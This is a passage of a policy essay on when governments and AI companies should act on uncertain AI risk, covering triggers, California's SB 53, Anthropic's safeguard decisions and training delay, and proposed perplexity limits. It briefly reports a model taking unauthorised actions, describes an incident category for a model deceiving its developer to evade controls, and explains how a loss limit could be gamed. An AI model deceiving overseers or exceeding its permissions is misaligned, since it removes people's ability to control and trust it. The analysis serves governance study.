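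Waiting is more attractive when the credence is close to the agency's 10 percent threshold. Suppose the three signs came from one source, so the credence is 9.5 percent, and a year's news will move it to 15 or 4 percent. Acting now would lose 50 million dollars on average. Waiting is worth 250 million if the delay does no harm, and 100 million if the delay removes a fifth of the effect. The asymmetry argument therefore supports immediate action least when the decision is close and new evidence will arrive soon.

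### Measures that help in every scenario

Waiting is unnecessary for some measures because they are useful anyway. Suppose the agency's backup systems would also prevent 500 million dollars of losses from ordinary power cuts and cyberattacks. Their net cost falls to 500 million dollars, and the agency's threshold falls to 5 percent. It should then act at a credence of 9.5 percent. At 30 percent it would gain nothing by waiting, since even a fall to 6 percent would leave it above the threshold.

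Preparing for several futures at once follows this logic. Xavier proposes that public institutions adopt rules they could use whether AI progress slowed, continued at its present rate or accelerated. Sarma and colleagues add that governments need not act on everything at the same time. They propose matching safety and security measures to what AI systems can do, adjusting programmes for displaced workers as the labour market changes, and continuing to invest in innovation regardless of the forecasts.

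That division seems sensible for harms that governments can repair after they appear. A retraining programme that starts a year late still helps people, but better security for an AI model does nothing once someone has stolen the model. It is also easy to label too many measures "useful in every scenario". If ordinary power cuts would have cost 50 million dollars instead of 500 million, the agency's threshold would be 9.5 percent, barely lower than before.

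### Measures that produce evidence

A government that waits without collecting evidence bears the losses from delay and learns little. For the agency, learning today whether its credence should be 54 or 6 percent would be worth 200 million dollars, the difference in value between deciding with that information and acting now without it. Perfect knowledge of whether transformative AI will arrive in time would be worth 700 million. The agency should pay no more than these amounts for the evidence, and a reporting duty usually costs a government far less.

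Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy" for this reason, and two American states have adopted some of it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also protects employees who disclose serious risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the usual 15-day deadline to 72 hours. The main duties in both laws apply to companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, so small competitors avoid much of the paperwork.

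What we can learn from such laws depends on how they define an incident. Several of SB 53's categories apply only after someone has died or been injured, or after a catastrophic risk has caused harm, so these reports would come too late to warn of the first disaster. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could report this before anyone is hurt, but only if it notices the deception and decides that it meets the definition. An absence of reports would therefore be only weak evidence that nothing had happened.

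### Triggers

A trigger is an observation chosen in advance that sets off a planned response or review. A government can use one to postpone some or all of a measure without having to restart the debate when the evidence changes.

Holden Karnofsky developed the idea for AI companies in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready. In one example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users cannot easily get this help from it. People who disagree about when AI will have that capability, or whether it ever will, can accept the same commitment, since a sceptic expects never to have to act on it. Karnofsky had a personal stake in the subject because he is married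 to Anthropic's president, and he joined the company in 2025.

Xavier proposes that governments use similar rules, under which certain capabilities or patterns of misuse would automatically trigger independent review, tighter access or suspension. Officials would also review the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier has not tested this scheme on a real institution.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for revising plans that assume transformative AI is far away. The first is that AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and the second is that they substantially automate more than half of AI research. Outsiders can check only the first with public tests.

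A trigger also has to go off early enough for the response to be ready. Suppose an agency fears AI with a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and needs twelve months to prepare. At METR's current estimate, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so it would grow about tenfold while the agency prepared. The trigger therefore has to be set at about 200 hours, or five working weeks. If the horizon doubled only every 210 days, as it did on average over the longer record, the agency could wait until about 600 hours. The best models are now at about one working week and would reach 200 hours in roughly eight months at the current pace.

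Sarma and colleagues caution that AI has crossed thresholds before without any response. One likely reason is that naming a threshold is much easier than agreeing on the response. A response would also hurt some people's interests, and those people have a reason to argue, sometimes correctly, that the test was flawed or that the capability is less dangerous than expected. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to revise thresholds, or replace the measure they use, as technology changes. However, the easier a threshold is to revise, the less confident anyone can be that crossing it will lead to action. A reasonable compromise is to let officials revise a threshold on fixed dates but not after a company has reached it.

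### Safeguards for a danger nobody could rule out

Anthropic applied an if-then commitment when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only ordinary internet access scored 25 percent on average, and those who also used the model scored 63 percent, each give or take 13 points. A better plan does not show that someone could carry it out in a laboratory. Anthropic said that it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

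It adopted the stricter safeguards anyway. Filters blocked a narrow range of requests about such weapons, and better security made it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The drawbacks were moderate. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the filters increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24 percent and made the model refuse an additional 0.38 percent of users' requests in normal traffic.

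"We can't rule it out" was a good reason to act here because the possible harm was many deaths, most users would hardly notice the filters, and Anthropic could remove them if later tests were reassuring. It would be a terrible reason for an expensive measure, because very little can be ruled out. In the terms of the agency's calculation, the threshold for acting was low because the cost was so small compared with the possible loss. But Anthropic designed the policy, interpreted the tests and made the decision itself. Under the policy, the decision belonged to its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, then Jared Kaplan. An outside judge matters more when a company has an incentive to find its model safe, and here Anthropic reached the conclusion that cost it money.

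### A threshold met on expected progress

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met another threshold in its safety policy, for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. The announcement was in an amended S-1, which an American company files before it sells shares to the public. The policy counts expected speed-ups as well as observed ones. Anthropic said it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models.

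A trigger based on expectations gives a company more time to prepare, since it can start before the dangerous model exists. But outsiders find this kind of trigger harder to check, because it depends on the company's private judgement about its next model rather than on a test they can repeat. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could lower its forecast of what the model will be able to do.

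Anthropic made the official judgement in this case, but it had some outside evidence, since METR had published its assessment of Anthropic five days earlier. METR thought the July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, which suggests that a stricter reading of the existing evidence could have led to the same finding months sooner.

The cost of the announcement is hard to measure. Telling prospective investors about a serious danger could lower the price they will pay for shares, but it also implies that the company expects extremely rapid progress, which many investors would welcome. Since a company might make the announcement either to warn investors or to attract them, the filing alone is weak evidence about the danger. Such a finding also does nothing to reduce risk until the company changes its behavior.

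### A six-week delay in training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for such a change two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies should improve its capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted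 the decision.

In November Anthropic acted on a judgement about what its next model would require, whereas it had paused some training earlier in the year in response to observed harm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the earlier pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents in late July, in one of which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

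The delay had real drawbacks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), though they had fallen below their initial price the week before, and one morning's trading is weak evidence.

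The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because Anthropic stopped one training run but not its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, then use those improvements in the run that starts in January.

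If the estimate is right, Anthropic gave up about 17 days of training for each day it delayed dangerous capabilities. Amodei's stated purpose was to have better security and alignment when training began, which the estimate doesn't measure. The trade would be a poor one if delay were the only aim, but six weeks of work by 100 more people might improve security and alignment a good deal. Finding out would require comparing the company's security and alignment in November and in January.

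Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic commits not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). The wait is meant to prevent each model from immediately helping to build the next, and to give people time to study it. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

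Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The table gives their estimates alongside Lifland's, which are medians and assume that companies apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Length of wait | AI automates all AI research (Lifland) | AI automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
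|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

A short wait repeated with every AI model can therefore achieve more than a single longer delay. Its effect is still limited, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had hoped pacing might gain "an extra year or two", and 126 days is about a third of one year. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, which had trouble reproducing the speed-up METR found at Anthropic, so their agreement adds little confidence.

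Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days wholly inadequate. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. Lifland sees value in a company practising the technique, but also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, because learning to make superintelligence safe may take many years. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

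Option value doesn't settle this disagreement, because Häggström and Lifland stress that nobody can reverse a loss of control over AI, while Amodei stresses that a democracy might never recover a lost lead. The estimates do show that Anthropic's measures are much smaller than the danger Amodei describes. The measures make more sense as a first test of whether a company can slow down than as a proportionate response to the risk.

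Anthropic decided for itself that its standards were too low, and will presumably also decide when they are high enough. Amodei's proposals for legislation would give outsiders more of a role. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training or internally deploying a new frontier model, give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and submit to tests by government agencies or licensed organisations. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports these ideas but expects people to dispute the judgements involved, because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle them.

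### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's leaders, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability level. Amodei's waiting period instead limits how fast AI improves.

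Altman and Brockman say that the limits can evolve as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair objection to a limit that each company can move when it likes. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a more definite limit. Companies would agree on a level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would not go beyond it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

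The known facts were OpenAI's own loss figures, which had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026. Publishing them had a downside, because they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", as Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki saying. The limits have not yet required OpenAI to give anything up, because they are only a proposal.

Kaplan responded on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit on loss would be easy to game, would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, and would encourage companies to rely more on that method.

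Loss can be gamed because it depends only on the log probabilities a model gives to the correct text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives every Z a probability of zero.

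A developer could also cheat less completely by training a model to put half of its probability on a meaningless symbol, which the company's software would then remove. This would halve the probability of every correct piece of text, adding log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, its loss is now falling by about 0.156 a year, so the trick would hide more than four years of progress at the current rate without making the model less useful. An auditor with access to the model would catch it easily. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes with a legitimate purpose, such as training a model to predict several pieces of text at once, because people could honestly disagree about whether these count as gaming.

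Reinforcement learning is the more serious problem. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that companies' pretrained models are already good enough to become a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That AI could then probably build more capable systems without breaking the limit. In this case, companies could comply with the trigger and still reach the danger it was meant to prevent.

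A limit can also set up a sudden jump in capabilities later. While it held, companies would keep discovering better methods that they weren't allowed to use in pretraining. If they later dropped the limit, or one company broke it, capabilities could quickly reach nearly the level they would have reached without it. Larsen and colleagues observe that almost every proposal for slowing AI has this drawback. They think the limit would still be worth having, since it would provide extra time and companies might lift it gradually. They would prefer one that also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

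Their judgement seems right if the companies treat the limit as a first standard to improve on. An imperfect limit could do harm if governments accepted it in place of better ones, but Kaplan's objections mostly show that perplexity can't be the only measure. Larsen and colleagues also support the limit only if a reasonable third party decides whether a company has complied, and Pachocki did not propose one. Without such a judge, a company about to cross the limit would itself decide whether its safeguards were good enough.
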